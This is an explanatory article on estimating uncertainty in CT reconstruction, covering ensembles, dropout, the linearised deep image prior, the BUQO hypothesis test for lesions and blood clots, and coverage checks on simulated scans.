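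*UncertaINR* (Vasconcelos, He and colleagues, 2022) compared dropout with other methods on CT. It used an implicit neural representation, a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns the attenuation there. The software fits this network to one patient's scan, with a total-variation penalty, so it needs no archive of past patients, only a few images for choosing the settings.

Uncertainty about the weights has a different meaning in a network fitted to a single scan. Many sets of weights fit the scan, and their images differ largely because of noise and missing views. The spread between the images is therefore mostly data uncertainty, and it can't reveal gaps in training data because the network has no training archive.

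The comparison also included Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to take long steps through the space of weights. Researchers often treat it as the gold standard for Bayesian neural networks. The test data were simulated scans of eight abdominal slices, with 60 or 120 views and added Gaussian noise.

Vasconcelos and colleagues measured calibration by taking a central range of the reconstructed values at each pixel, such as the middle 80 per cent, and finding the share of pixels whose true value fell within that range. The calibration error is the average gap between the target share (80 per cent in this example) and the observed share over many targets, so 0 is perfect. The table also gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the mean image.

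| Method | SNR, 60 views (dB) | Calibration error, 60 views | SNR, 120 views (dB) | Calibration error, 120 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks | 27.29 | 0.224 | 28.83 | 0.222 |
| Ten networks | 27.28 | 0.144 | 28.82 | 0.162 |
| One network with dropout | 27.38 | 0.078 | 28.65 | 0.071 |
| Ten networks with dropout | 27.46 | 0.045 | 28.74 | 0.053 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the weights | 27.10 | 0.074 | 28.50 | 0.085 |
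| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the pixels, without a network | 25.10 | 0.102 | 26.82 | 0.102 |

All the network methods were about equally accurate, but their calibration differed greatly. The plain ensembles were overconfident, meaning that their images differed less from one another than from the truth. One network with dropout had about half the calibration error of ten networks without it. This surprised Vasconcelos and colleagues, since ensembles usually do best in tasks such as image classification. They don't fully know why, but suspect that the capacity of the individual networks plays a part. The ensembles' small number of images may also contribute, since dropout can supply as many as the user wants. Even with ten perfect posterior samples, the true value would fall outside their range 2 times in 11.

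Hamiltonian Monte Carlo should come closest to the exact posterior for the weights, yet it was no better calibrated than the ten networks with dropout. Adjusting how sharply the sampler concentrated on the most probable weights could improve either accuracy or calibration, but not both. Either the sampler had not explored the posterior properly or the assumed prior for the weights was poor, and computing the posterior more exactly would help only in the first case.

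The calibration error averages over all pixels, so eight slices with low errors don't show that the probability of a small lesion is right.

### The linearised deep image prior

The deep image prior, which Bhadra and colleagues used as a comparison, also fits a network to a single scan. It gives one image, x̂, and no measure of uncertainty. Antorán, Barbano and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Computed Tomography with a Linearised Deep Image Prior*, add one by replacing the network with a straight-line approximation around its fitted weights θ̂:

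h(θ) = x̂ + J (θ − θ̂)

The matrix J shows how much each pixel changes when each weight changes slightly. The image now depends linearly on the weights. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and the weights have a Gaussian prior with covariance P, the posterior for the image is also Gaussian. The method centres it on x̂, and its covariance is

J (JᵀAᵀAJ/σ² + P⁻¹)⁻¹ Jᵀ

The term with A represents the information from the scan about the weights. Suppose a single weight, with a prior standard deviation of 2, changes the brightness of a spot by 10 HU per unit. Before the scan, the spot's brightness has a standard deviation of 20 HU. If one unit of the weight changes the measurement by 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the posterior variance of the weight is 1/(1/0.25 + 1/4), or about 0.24, and the standard deviation of the brightness falls to 4.9 HU. If the weight changes the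 image only within the null space, AJ is zero and the standard deviation stays at 20 HU.

Total variation does not fit this scheme directly because its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so it has no curvature to build a Gaussian from. Antorán and colleagues instead use a Gaussian prior that links neighbouring weights within each of the network's filters, and they favour settings that produce images with low total variation.

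They tested the method on simulated scans of 50 small images of Japanese characters. They scored the results by log-likelihood, which is higher when the predicted distribution gives more density to the true image. With five angles, the linearised method scored 1.90 and dropout scored 0.74. With 30 angles, the scores were 3.09 and 2.05. The two methods' reconstructions were about equally accurate, so the linearised method's higher scores came mainly from better estimates of uncertainty.

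Antorán and colleagues also applied the method to a measured X-ray scan of a walnut, reconstructing a single slice of 501 by 501 pixels. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) presents the same method and reports that its uncertainty maps predict errors better than earlier methods for the deep image prior. Fitting the image took less than 0.1 hours, but tuning the prior took 26 to 35 hours, and preparing the covariance of the measurements and drawing 4,096 samples took another 5. Approximations cut the sampling step from 2.4 hours to about 0.3.

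The method's main weakness for lesion detection is that a Gaussian has only one peak. If x̂ shows healthy liver at 60 HU, the posterior describes small variations around 60 HU and can't assign a separate 34 per cent probability to a lesion at 40 HU. Antorán and colleagues chose to consider only images near x̂. They argue that the full posterior is intractable and that people without training in probability would have little use for it but could read a single image with a map of its uncertainty. Staying near x̂ is reasonable for a blurred edge but not for a lesion that is either present or absent.

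### Patients unlike the training set

A patient may differ from the training patients because of a rare disease, an implant or a different scanner. To test such a case, Ekmekci and Cetin (2023) simulated a scan of a chest CT image and reconstructed it with a single GAN and with their ensemble of five. They then inserted a synthetic metal implant into the spine and repeated the simulated scan and both reconstructions.

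They use the maps from this experiment to illustrate that an ensemble can quantify the generator's own uncertainty, which a single GAN cannot do. The reasoning is that training fixes how the networks handle familiar anatomy but leaves them freer to differ on unfamiliar objects. A single image with one artificial object can't show how often an ensemble would flag an unusual patient or raise a false alarm. Metal is also easy to recognise, so a faint tumour of an unfamiliar kind would be a more useful test.

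Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, warn that the members of an ensemble share the same training data and can therefore "fail in unison" on unfamiliar images. They propose varying the measurements instead of the network, by reconstructing the image several times from different subsets of the views. The reconstructions should agree if the patient resembles the training set. For an unfamiliar patient, the prior pulls them away from the truth, and they should vary more with the choice of views.

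They tested this idea on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. They trained a network only on zeros and used it as a prior for simulated CT scans of all ten digits, with 11, 22 or 33 views and a detector of 22 pixels. For each of 100 test images, they drew ten random sets of measurements and compared the ten reconstructions. Reconstructions of zeros varied less and were more accurate than those of the other digits. The difference was clearest with 11 views, where the prior has the most influence because there are only 242 measurements for 784 pixels. Even for the unfamiliar digits, the learned prior gave better images than filtered back-projection.

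The experiment does not quite match the proposed use because Kim and Fridovich-Keil simulated a new set of measurements for each reconstruction, whereas a hospital would have to divide one scan and would have fewer views for each image. They also list two limitations. An unusually noisy scan of a familiar patient can trigger a false alarm, and the method cannot detect an unfamiliar feature that does not affect the measurements. A third limitation follows from the stability theorems. If the network replaces an unfamiliar lesion with the same normal tissue for every subset of views, the reconstructions agree even though they are all wrong.

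The variation between reconstructions is so far only an indicator, without a threshold or a known error rate. Conformal methods can supply a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, but they need calibration scans from patients similar to the new one.

### Errors in the scanner's calibration

The methods so far assume that the forward model is correct, although it also contains measured quantities. Before a scan, operators record flat frames, with the beam on and nothing in its path, and dark frames, with the beam off. For a raw reading p, a flat reading f and a dark reading d, the software calculates the line integral as

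−ln[(p − d) / (f − d)]

Suppose a detector element should read 10,100 in the flat frame and 100 in the dark frame, and it reads 1,100 behind the patient. The line integral is ln 10, or 2.303. If the recorded flat value is 100 too high, the result becomes 2.313. This 0.01 error is about five times the effect of the faint lesion in the first section, which changed the line integral by 0.002. Random noise varies from view to view and partly averages out, but this error affects the same detector element in every view and can produce a ring in the image. An ensemble would not reveal the error if all its networks used the same faulty calibration.

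Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, include such errors in the likelihood. They treat the calibration values ψ as uncertain and average over them:

p(y | x) = average of p(y | x, ψ) over plausible values of ψ

They approximate this average by a Gaussian whose covariance is the sum of the ordinary noise covariance and the covariance of the errors that a wrong calibration would cause. The reconstruction then gives less weight to mismatches that look like calibration errors. If calibration errors add nine times the noise variance to a pattern in the data, that pattern receives a tenth of its usual weight. Patterns that calibration errors don't affect keep their full weight, so the method loses less information than one that assumes more noise everywhere.

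For CT, they used the synchrotron scan of a rock from DM4CT and estimated the calibration uncertainty from 20 flat and 20 dark frames. They reconstructed each of 50 cross-sections 12 times from 60 views. The average PSNR of a single sample rose from 25.94 to 26.15 dB, equivalent to a reduction in squared error of about 5 per cent. A score for each set of 12 samples, treated as a probability forecast, improved by about 3 per cent. The original sampler used only one flat and one dark frame. Giving it the averages of all the frames left the gain almost unchanged, so the benefit came from modelling the uncertainty and not from better calibration values.

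All 50 cross-sections improved, but they came from one scan of one rock, so the result is weak evidence about patients. The implementation also changes only the direction of the pull towards the data, not its overall strength, so the spread of the samples may differ from what Bayes' rule would give.

The gain also holds only on average. For a simplified linear model with one uncertain calibration value, Shangguan and Goyal show that ignoring the uncertainty gives a smaller error when the true value is close to the estimate. The threshold for this distance is at most 0.71 standard deviations, so if the calibration errors are Gaussian, the correction could slightly worsen up to about half of the scans.

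The method can correct only for the kinds of error that its users include in the model. Twenty frames show how the detector fluctuates while they are being recorded, but they do not show later drift in its response or patient movement during the scan.

### Errors that leave no disagreement

Suppose no training scan contains a certain disease, and the trained prior gives it a probability of one in a million. Even if the scan data are 1,000 times more likely with the disease than without it, its posterior probability is only about 0.1 per cent. Five networks trained on the same archive could all give similarly low probabilities and reconstruct normal tissue, so the estimated model uncertainty would be close to zero. If the prior probability were exactly zero, the posterior would be zero whatever the scan data.

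The networks may handle an unfamiliar disease differently, so it will sometimes be noticed. Disagreement between them is therefore a reason for caution, but agreement is weak evidence that the image is right. The networks can also agree because they have learned the same faults from the training images. If the reference images have blurred small vessels, for example, every network learns to blur them.

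Comparing the reconstruction with the scan data can expose some of these errors. If a disease changes the expected counts by much more than the noise, an image of normal tissue will not reproduce the measured counts, even if many networks produce the same image. A change in the null space does not alter the expected counts, so only a different examination could reveal the disease.

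## Testing one suspicious feature: demonstrations in the liver and the lung

A radiologist who notices a dark spot in a low-dose image wants to know whether the spot is really in the patient. A posterior can be used to calculate the probability that it is, if someone first defines "the spot is there" as a property that software can check in any image. Adler and Öktem did this for a possible tumour in the liver, using samples from their GAN. Other methods search for an image that fits the scan but lacks the feature, which requires no sampling. Researchers have tried this on blood clots in the lung.

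### A dark spot in the liver

The average of the 1,000 samples showed a dark spot in the test patient's liver. Adler and Öktem tested it as follows:

1. Outline the spot and a reference region in the liver around it.
2. In each sample, subtract the mean brightness of the spot from that of the reference region. The difference is the contrast, Δ.
3. Count the samples in which Δ is greater than 10 HU.

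More than 95 per cent of the samples passed, so the estimated probability that the spot exists, in this sense, was above 95 per cent. The patient's normal-dose scan also showed the spot. With 1,000 samples, a share near 95 per cent has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so drawing more samples would hardly have changed the result.

The probability of a spot depends on the threshold for Δ. If Δ has a mean of 15 HU and a standard deviation of 5 HU, the probability is 84 per cent with a threshold of 10 HU and 98 per cent with 5 HU. Contrast alone also cannot establish a diagnosis, since a cyst or a fatty patch can be as dark as a tumour.

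Two known faults of the samples affect Δ in opposite directions. The learned prior faded the spot, which made the test harder to pass. Some samples also contained false bright vessels, which would make the test easier to pass if they fell inside the reference region. A false vessel that covered 5 per cent of the region and was 100 HU too bright would add 5 HU to Δ.

The result agreed with the normal-dose scan, but this was a single test on a spot that was real. Software that gave every dark spot a probability of 95 per cent would have passed the same test. To measure false alarms, researchers would also need to test spots that look convincing at 2 per cent of the dose but are absent from the normal-dose scan.

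### Why a map of pixel uncertainties cannot answer the question

A map of standard deviations shows how uncertain each pixel is, but the test concerns the average of many pixels. For n pixels that each have a standard deviation σ, and in which every pair has a correlation r, the variance of the average is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1) r]

If 100 pixels each have a standard deviation of 20 HU, their average has a standard deviation of 2 HU when the pixels are independent. When every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the average has a standard deviation of about 11 HU, even though the map of per-pixel standard deviations is the same.

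Correlation between the spot and its surroundings also matters, because Δ is the difference between the two. The table assumes a spot and a reference region of 100 pixels each, Gaussian errors and an expected contrast of 15 HU.

| How the pixels vary together | Standard deviation of Δ | Probability that Δ exceeds 10 HU |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2.8 HU | 96% |
| Correlation of 0.3 within each region, none between them | 15.7 HU | 63% |
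| Correlation of 0.3 between all pixels | 2.4 HU | 98% |

The second row resembles a lesion that is either entirely present or absent. In the third row, much of the uncertainty is about the brightness of the whole liver, and this shared uncertainty cancels when one region is subtracted from the other. Assuming that pixels vary independently can therefore overstate or understate the uncertainty about a spot. Posterior samples avoid this problem because the software computes Δ within each complete image, and the samples already include the posterior's correlations between pixels.

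Adler and Öktem also ran the test with their direct networks, but they assumed independent pixels, which understated the variance of Δ. The probability was still above 95 per cent. The spot was clear enough that the error in the variance did not change the result, but it might for a fainter spot. Training a network to estimate the distribution of Δ directly would avoid the assumption, but they consider this unfeasible in general.

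### Choosing the spot after seeing the image

Adler and Öktem chose which spot to test by looking at an image made from the same scan they used for the test. Radiologists would do the same, since nobody knows in advance where a lesion might be. But a search through a noisy image will always find something that looks suspicious, even if there is no lesion.

If a healthy liver is divided into 200 patches and noise gives the measured contrast of each patch a standard deviation of 5 HU, the darkest patch will have a measured contrast of about 13.7 HU on average. If the analysis treats every contrast as equally likely beforehand, the posterior for this patch is centred on 13.7 HU, with a 77 per cent probability that the contrast exceeds 10 HU, even though the patch contains no lesion.

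A better prior would account for the rarity of lesions. Suppose one patch in 1,000 contains a lesion with a contrast of 15 HU, and the others have no contrast. A measurement of 13.7 HU is about 41 times as probable with a lesion as without one, so the posterior probability of a lesion is about 4 per cent. This figure needs no further correction for the search, because the radiologist's choice of patch adds no information about the patient beyond what is in the scan.

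Choosing which feature to test after seeing the image is harmless if the prior gives lesions their true frequency and the posterior is computed correctly. If the prior makes lesions too common, searching the image tends to find the places where noise most resembles a lesion.

### A conservative region around the MAP image

In a test with a 128 by 128 pixel image, Pereyra needed about 40 hours of MCMC to find the exact limits of the credible regions. Pereyra's approximate region requires only the MAP image, which took 0.75 seconds to find.

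The region applies to log-concave posteriors. With g again the negative logarithm of the posterior density, it contains every image of n pixels for which

g(x) ≤ g(x_MAP) + n + √(16 n ln(3/α))

The region contains at least 1 − α of the posterior probability. The formula combines two properties of log-concave posteriors. The average of g over the posterior is at most n above its minimum, which gives the term n. Individual values of g are rarely far from that average, as described earlier, which gives the square root. The region is conservative, meaning it always contains the smallest credible region of the same level.

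For a 512 by 512 image and α = 0.01, n is 262,144 and the square-root term is about 4,891. The region therefore includes images whose g is up to 267,035 above the minimum, which means their density can be lower than the MAP image's by a factor of exp(267,035).

The Gaussian example from the second section shows how loose Pereyra's region is. If every pixel has an independent error of standard deviation 1, the exact 99 per cent region allows g to rise by about 131,900, and Pereyra's allows about twice that. The exact region extends 514 units from the MAP image in every direction, and Pereyra's extends 731.

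Removing a spot of 100 pixels that differs from its surroundings by d standard deviations raises g by 50d². The edited image falls outside Pereyra's region only if d exceeds 73. With a standard deviation of 20 HU per pixel, that is a contrast of about 1,460 HU, more than the difference between water and air. Even with the exact region, the spot would need a contrast of about 1,030 HU. If the test covered only the spot's average brightness, a contrast of 4.7 HU would be enough to put the probability of zero or negative contrast at 1 per cent.

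Most of the loss therefore comes from using a region for the whole image to test 100 pixels. The MAP image has a density so far above that of a typical sample that removing a lesion rarely lowers it enough to put the image outside the region. Pereyra acknowledges that the test overestimates uncertainty for this reason, and that the posterior of the relevant pixels would be more accurate but is usually too hard to compute.

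The method can still confirm a feature when the data are precise. Pereyra reconstructed a standard test image from 15 per cent of its Fourier coefficients and examined three spots with a brightness of 0.3 on a background of 0.2. Replacing the spots with the background raised g to 291,000, above the limit of 153,000 at α = 0.01, so the edited image was implausible. With ten times as much noise, the edited image had a g of 12,700, below the limit of 28,500 even at the less strict level of α = 0.2, so the test could not rule it out.

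Pereyra reports that the approximate limits were about 3 and 20 per cent too high in these two tests. But the limit includes g(x_MAP), which is large in the low-noise test. The error is roughly a third of the permitted rise above g(x_MAP) in both tests.

### Searching for an image without the structure

Editing the MAP image tests only one image without the structure. If that image is implausible, a different one might still fit the scan. Repetti, Pereyra and Wiaux (2018), in *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Inverse Problems via Convex Optimization*, therefore search through a whole set of such images. Their method, Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification by Optimization (BUQO), compares two hypotheses:

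- H₀: the structure is absent from the true image.
- H₁: the structure is present in the true image.

Let S be the set of images without the structure, and C the conservative region around the MAP image. BUQO starts from an image in S, moves to the nearest image in C, then to the nearest image in S, and repeats. Both sets are convex, so this procedure finds the smallest distance between them. If the sets overlap, it ends at an image in both, which is a plausible image without the structure. If a gap remains, S lies entirely outside C. Since C holds at least 99 per cent of the probability, S holds at most 1 per cent, and the test rejects H₀.

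The size of the gap gives a confidence measure:

ρ = (distance between C and S) / (distance between the MAP image and its edited version without the structure)

If the structure covers 100 pixels and has a contrast of 20 HU in the MAP image, the denominator is √100 × 20 = 200. A gap of 50 then gives ρ = 0.25, so about a quarter of the structure's contrast survives in even the least favourable image in C. Because ρ measures brightness, this does not mean that the structure has a 25 per cent probability of being real. The search stops before the gap reaches zero, so Repetti and colleagues treat any ρ up to about 3 per cent as zero.

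In a simulated MRI scan of a brain, two artefacts scored 0.02 and 0.01 per cent, so the test confirmed neither. In other simulations, one structure scored between 59 and 97 per cent, depending on the noise and the number of measurements, and another between 0.6 and 11 per cent. One of the second structure's scores was 3.18 per cent, which confirms it at a tolerance of 3 per cent but would not at 4 per cent.

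BUQO is less loose in practice than the Gaussian calculation suggests, because it treats the noise differently. It assumes that the total size of the noise stays below a limit ε and excludes every image that misses the data by more:

‖Ax − y‖ ≤ ε and λ‖Ψx‖₁ ≤ λ‖Ψx_MAP‖₁ + n + √(16 n ln(3/α))

The second condition limits the roughness of the image, measured by ‖Ψx‖₁, which is the total variation for a suitable choice of Ψ. Repetti and colleagues set the weight λ so that λ‖Ψx_MAP‖₁ equals n. At 512 by 512 pixels and α = 0.01, an image can then be up to 2.02 times as rough as the MAP image and still count as plausible. This allowance applies only to the prior, and the data still impose a hard limit.

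The wide region also helps when a radiologist examines many features. If C contains the true image, every structure that BUQO confirms is real, however many the radiologist tests and however they were chosen. Under the model, the probability that all the confirmations are correct is therefore at least 99 per cent. By contrast, if twenty liver spots each had a 95 per cent probability of being real, one of them would be false on average.

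Repetti and colleagues define S by filling the structure's pixels with values smoothed inwards from the surrounding image and allowing a small deviation at each pixel. If each of 100 independent pixels in a healthy patient has a 68 per cent chance of staying within this tolerance, the chance that all of them do is 0.68¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. S can therefore have a tiny posterior probability even when no lesion is present. BUQO avoids confirming lesions everywhere because it confirms one only when S and C have no images in common, and C contains images much smoother than a typical sample. The 1 per cent in the theorem therefore bounds the probability of unusually smooth tissue, which is not quite what a radiologist means by "no lesion".

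### Blood clots in the lung

A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Doctors look for it with CT after injecting a contrast agent, so that the clot shows as a darker gap in the bright blood. Embolisms cause about 30,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom, according to *Uncertainty quantification in computed tomography pulmonary angiography* (Rambojun, Komber and colleagues, 2024). Mistaking an artefact for a clot is harmful too, because the patient then receives anticoagulants, which increase the risk of bleeding.

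Rambojun and colleagues applied BUQO to two slices from clinical scans, both containing embolisms. They treated the clinical images as the truth and simulated new scans of them instead of using the scanner's measurements. The simulations used parallel rays, 450 detector elements and 50, 100, 200, 300 or 450 angles, with Gaussian noise added at several levels. They computed a MAP image from each simulated scan. Experienced radiologists then outlined the real embolisms, along with artefacts caused by the poor data that looked enough like embolisms to be worth testing.

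For each outlined area, S contained the images in which that area resembled its surroundings. The area's pixels had to be close to the median brightness of nearby pixels, the variation between them had to be similar to the variation nearby, and no value could be negative. The software set the tolerances from histograms of the surrounding pixels.

The confidence measure ρ for the real embolisms rose with the number of angles and fell with the noise. For one embolism, the paper shows three settings in order of increasing ρ: 50 angles with a noise level of 0.007, 200 angles with 0.035, and 450 angles with 0.007. The second setting gave a higher ρ than the first despite having five times the noise, which suggests that the missing views were the main problem in the first scan.

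Three artefacts had a ρ of zero, so the test correctly did not confirm them. However, their scans had only 50 angles and a noise level of 0.175, 5 to 25 times that of the three embolism examples. A real clot might also have scored zero with such poor data. A fairer comparison would use real clots and artefacts of similar size and contrast, scanned at the same settings.

Rambojun and colleagues note that when ρ is above zero, a radiologist would not necessarily consider the image found by the search normal, although images with ρ close to 1 tended to be realistic. The region C can therefore contain images that match the data but are anatomically unrealistic. Their formula for C sets the weight λ to 1, so its strictness depends on the units of the pixel values. If pixel values lay between 0 and 1 and the penalty were total variation, even an image of random noise would meet the roughness limit.

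The simulation also left out many real scanner errors. The same forward model generated the data and reconstructed the images, and the artefacts came from noise and missing views. In a hospital, dark streaks can also arise because tissue removes the lower-energy photons first. The simple forward model can fit the resulting measurements only by including such a streak in the image, so BUQO might confirm it as a real structure.

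The test takes little extra computing. In most runs, it needed about a fifth as many simulated projections as the reconstruction itself. Outlining each structure by hand took much longer. The condition on variation between pixels is unsuitable near a boundary, which is a drawback in narrow arteries, where the vessel wall is always close. Rambojun and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say it needs more realistic artefacts and clinical validation.

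### Letting a network fill the gap

The hand-written definition of S can produce flat or patchy areas that do not look like tissue. Wang, Tang and Repetti (2023), in *A Plug-and-Play Method with Inpainting Network for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging*, replace it with an inpainting network, which fills a masked area to match its surroundings. If G(x) is the image after filling, they count x as free of the structure when G(x) is nearly the same as x. The search looks for an image in C that the network changes as little as possible, and the confidence measure becomes

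ρ = ‖x − G(x)‖ / ‖x_MAP − G(x_MAP)‖

where x is the image that the search finds. Wang and colleagues use α = 0.01 and treat a ρ of up to 0.02 as zero.

The network was trained on brain MRI images and then applied to simulated CT without retraining. With 90 views, a real structure scored 0.54 in a simple CT test image, and another scored 0.27 in a realistic lung slice of 512 by 512 pixels. The test confirmed both structures. The lung result is a single example, with no false structure for comparison.

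In simulated MRI scans, the two versions of BUQO gave similar confidence values overall but sometimes differed. One real structure scored 0.43 with the network and 0.62 with the original method. The network's images looked more natural, but testing a structure of 170 pixels took an average of 21 seconds with the network and 5 seconds with the original.

The network also usually makes the search problem non-convex, so the software can stop at an image that is not the best one, in which case it overestimates ρ. Wang and colleagues describe this error as conservative, but it can make the test confirm a structure that a complete search would have left in doubt. The original version avoids this problem if its search runs to the end.

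### What "not rejected" means

A ρ of zero means only that at least one image without the structure belongs to C, not that the structure is false. Other images in C may contain the structure, and it may even be very probable. Repetti and colleagues state that S can lie entirely inside C and still have an arbitrarily small probability.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a real structure and an artefact in one simulated MRI scan both scored 0.018, just below the tolerance. Elsewhere in the paper, they conclude from similarly low scores that a checkerboard pattern is "certainly an artifact", although the test was inconclusive by their own rule. The pattern was indeed absent from the true image, but they knew this from the simulation.

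The tests differ in their assumptions as well as in their results:

| | Posterior samples | Original BUQO | BUQO with an inpainting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Learned from nine patients | Hand-written roughness penalty | Hand-written roughness penalty |
| Noise | Learned from pairs of images | Total size below a fixed limit | Total size below a fixed limit |
| The feature is absent if | Its contrast is at most 10 HU | The area resembles its surroundings | The network barely changes the area |
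| Main result | A probability | Confirmed or inconclusive | Confirmed or inconclusive |
| Meaning of a low result | The feature is unlikely, if the samples are right | No conclusion | No conclusion |

The difference is crucial when deciding whether to wait or follow up. In the earlier example, a follow-up was worthwhile if the probability of a lesion exceeded about 5 per cent. Posterior samples could in principle show that the probability is below this threshold. An inconclusive BUQO result is compatible with a probability of 1 per cent or 90 per cent, so a doctor who withheld treatment for a suspected clot because ρ was zero would be misusing the test.

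The theorem also allows a test in the opposite direction. The images in which a spot has a contrast of at least 10 HU also form a convex set, and if that set did not overlap C, the probability of such a spot would be at most 1 per cent. But C is so wide that the two sets would rarely be separate. In the Gaussian example, C includes images in which a 100-pixel spot is up to 73 standard deviations darker than in the MAP image.

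### How far the answer depends on the prior

The same scan can give very different probabilities of a lesion in different groups of patients. If half of the comparable spots in the training population are real lesions, and the scan data are 19 times as probable with a lesion as without one, the posterior probability of a lesion is 95 per cent. If only 5 per cent of such spots are real, the same data give a probability of 50 per cent. Because most of the patients in Adler and Öktem's data had cancer, the samples from their method may show tumours too often for patients at a general hospital, and nine training patients are too few to estimate how common tumours are in any population.

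BUQO's hand-written priors don't include how common disease is, and users often set the priors' strength by eye. Pereyra chose the penalty weight by hand to get a good reconstruction, and that weight then helped determine which images counted as plausible in the test.

Repetti and colleagues treat the likelihood, the prior and the set S as approximations. They attach little importance to a particular significance level because they do not believe the models are calibrated well enough to give accurate posterior probabilities. They also warn against reading the results as error rates over repeated scans. On this view, a confirmed structure is evidence that the scan data support it under the stated model, but the "99 per cent" attached to it should not be taken literally.

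## Checking the probabilities over many simulated scans

Repetti and colleagues warned against taking the 99 per cent attached to a confirmed structure literally. Researchers can test whether such a figure is right, but they need hundreds or thousands of scans with known true images, which in practice means simulated scans. A single patient isn't enough, because one true image either lies in the credible region or doesn't.

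### Counting how often the region contains the truth

For a target of 95 per cent, the procedure of Thong and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Pick a true image at random from a set of test images.
2. Simulate a scan of it with the forward model, including fresh noise.
3. Give the simulated data to the reconstruction method and compute the region that, according to the method, holds 95 per cent of the posterior probability.
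4. Record whether the true image lies inside.
5. Repeat many times and compare the share of hits, the coverage, with 95 per cent.

A method is overconfident if its coverage is below the target and conservative if its coverage is above it. With 2,500 repetitions, a coverage estimate near 95 per cent has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

The test works because, if the prior and the forward model are right, the true image is statistically another posterior sample, so a 95 per cent region contains it 95 per cent of the time. This fails when the prior is wrong. In the four-pixel scan, the flat image and the falling diagonal formed a 90 per cent region under prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the real frequencies were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the same region would contain the true image for only 70 per cent of patients.

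If a method has a formula for the posterior density, the region can be all images whose density exceeds some threshold. Otherwise, it can be a ball around the posterior mean, just large enough to contain 95 per cent of the samples.

Coverage of a whole image is a very strict test. In a 96 by 96 image with independent Gaussian errors, almost all samples lie in a thin shell around the mean. If a method understates the standard deviation of every pixel by 1 per cent, the coverage of its 95 per cent ball falls to 61 per cent. At 2 per cent it falls to 14 per cent, and at 5 per cent to almost zero. Overstating the standard deviation by 5 per cent raises the coverage to almost 100 per cent. The test is less sensitive when errors vary together across pixels, but a coverage of 0 or 100 per cent still doesn't show how wrong the spread is.

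### Rank histograms

Simulation-based calibration applies the same idea to a single number, such as the contrast of a spot. For each simulated scan, the software draws several posterior samples, computes the number in each sample and in the true image, and records the true value's rank among the samples. With nine samples there are ten possible ranks, from below all nine to above all nine. If the samples follow the correct posterior, each rank occurs in 10 per cent of the scans, so a histogram of the ranks is flat.

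The table shows what happens when the true contrast follows a Gaussian posterior and the sampler gets that posterior wrong.

| Samples | True value below all nine | True value above all nine | Shape of the histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Half the correct spread | 24% | 24% | High at both ends |
| Twice the correct spread | 2% | 2% | High in the middle |
| Correct spread, but one standard deviation too high | 34% | 2% | Sloping |

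The histogram therefore helps identify the fault, unlike a single coverage figure. But a flat histogram for one number doesn't show that the whole posterior is right, because a sampler could give every spot the correct contrast and still put the spots in the wrong places.

Software could also pass both tests by ignoring the scan and returning random images from the patient population, because the true image is a random draw from that population too. It would give every patient the same 5 per cent probability of a liver lesion, which is correct on average but useless for deciding whom to follow up. Passing therefore means little unless the posterior is also reasonably narrow.

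### Five methods on 2,500 blurred photographs

In 2024, Thong and colleagues applied the coverage test to five Bayesian methods. They took 96-by-96-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles, blurred each one by averaging over 3 by 3 pixels, and added a little Gaussian noise. They then used each method to undo the blur in 2,500 simulated measurements. The experiment took about 1,100 hours of GPU time.

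Two of the five methods used hand-written priors. One was a Gaussian model of smooth images and the other was total variation, both with strengths estimated from the data. Two more methods ran Langevin sampling with learned priors. One prior was log-concave, with about 5,000 parameters, and the other came from a denoising network with 558,016. The fifth method, the denoising diffusion restoration model (DDRM), used a diffusion network with 280 million parameters.

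| Method | Coverage at 80% target | At 95% | At 99% | At 99.9% | PSNR (dB) | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prior | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.08% | 30.1 | 0.6 |
| Total variation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.7 | 1.0 |
| Langevin, log-concave learned prior | 91.2% | 92.7% | 94.1% | 95.0% | 32.0 | 5.3 |
| Langevin, denoising network | 89.6% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 94.7% | 33.0 | 5.1 |
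| DDRM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 43.0 | 13.5 |

DDRM had by far the best image quality, yet its 95 per cent regions almost never contained the true image. Some methods worked on greyscale versions of the photographs and others on colour, so their PSNR scores are not strictly comparable, but the coverage result does not depend on comparing them.

The number of samples may explain part of DDRM's failure. Thong and colleagues drew only 100 per image from DDRM, but 20,000 to 50,000 from each of the other methods. The ball is centred on the average of those 100 samples, so its centre lies closer to them than to the true image. For colour photographs with independent errors, even a perfect sampler would therefore cover only about 24 per cent of the images at the 95 per cent target. At the 99.9 per cent target, where the ball has to hold all 100 samples, a perfect sampler would still cover about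 half. DDRM covered 1.8 per cent, so it was overconfident even after allowing for the small number of samples.

The total variation regions were meant to hold 80 per cent of the probability, but they contained the true image every time, so they were much too wide. This is the safer kind of error, and Thong and colleagues consider total variation more reliable than DDRM for judging uncertainty. But a radiologist who used such a wide region to test whether a faint lesion is real would often get an inconclusive answer.

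The Langevin methods' coverage is close to target at 95 per cent, but it hardly changes when the target does. With the log-concave prior, the 80 per cent regions missed 8.8 per cent of the images, rather than the 20 per cent expected of a calibrated method, and the 99.9 per cent regions missed 5.0 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. So the regions were too wide for most images and badly wrong for about one in twenty, and these two errors roughly cancelled near a target of 92 per cent.

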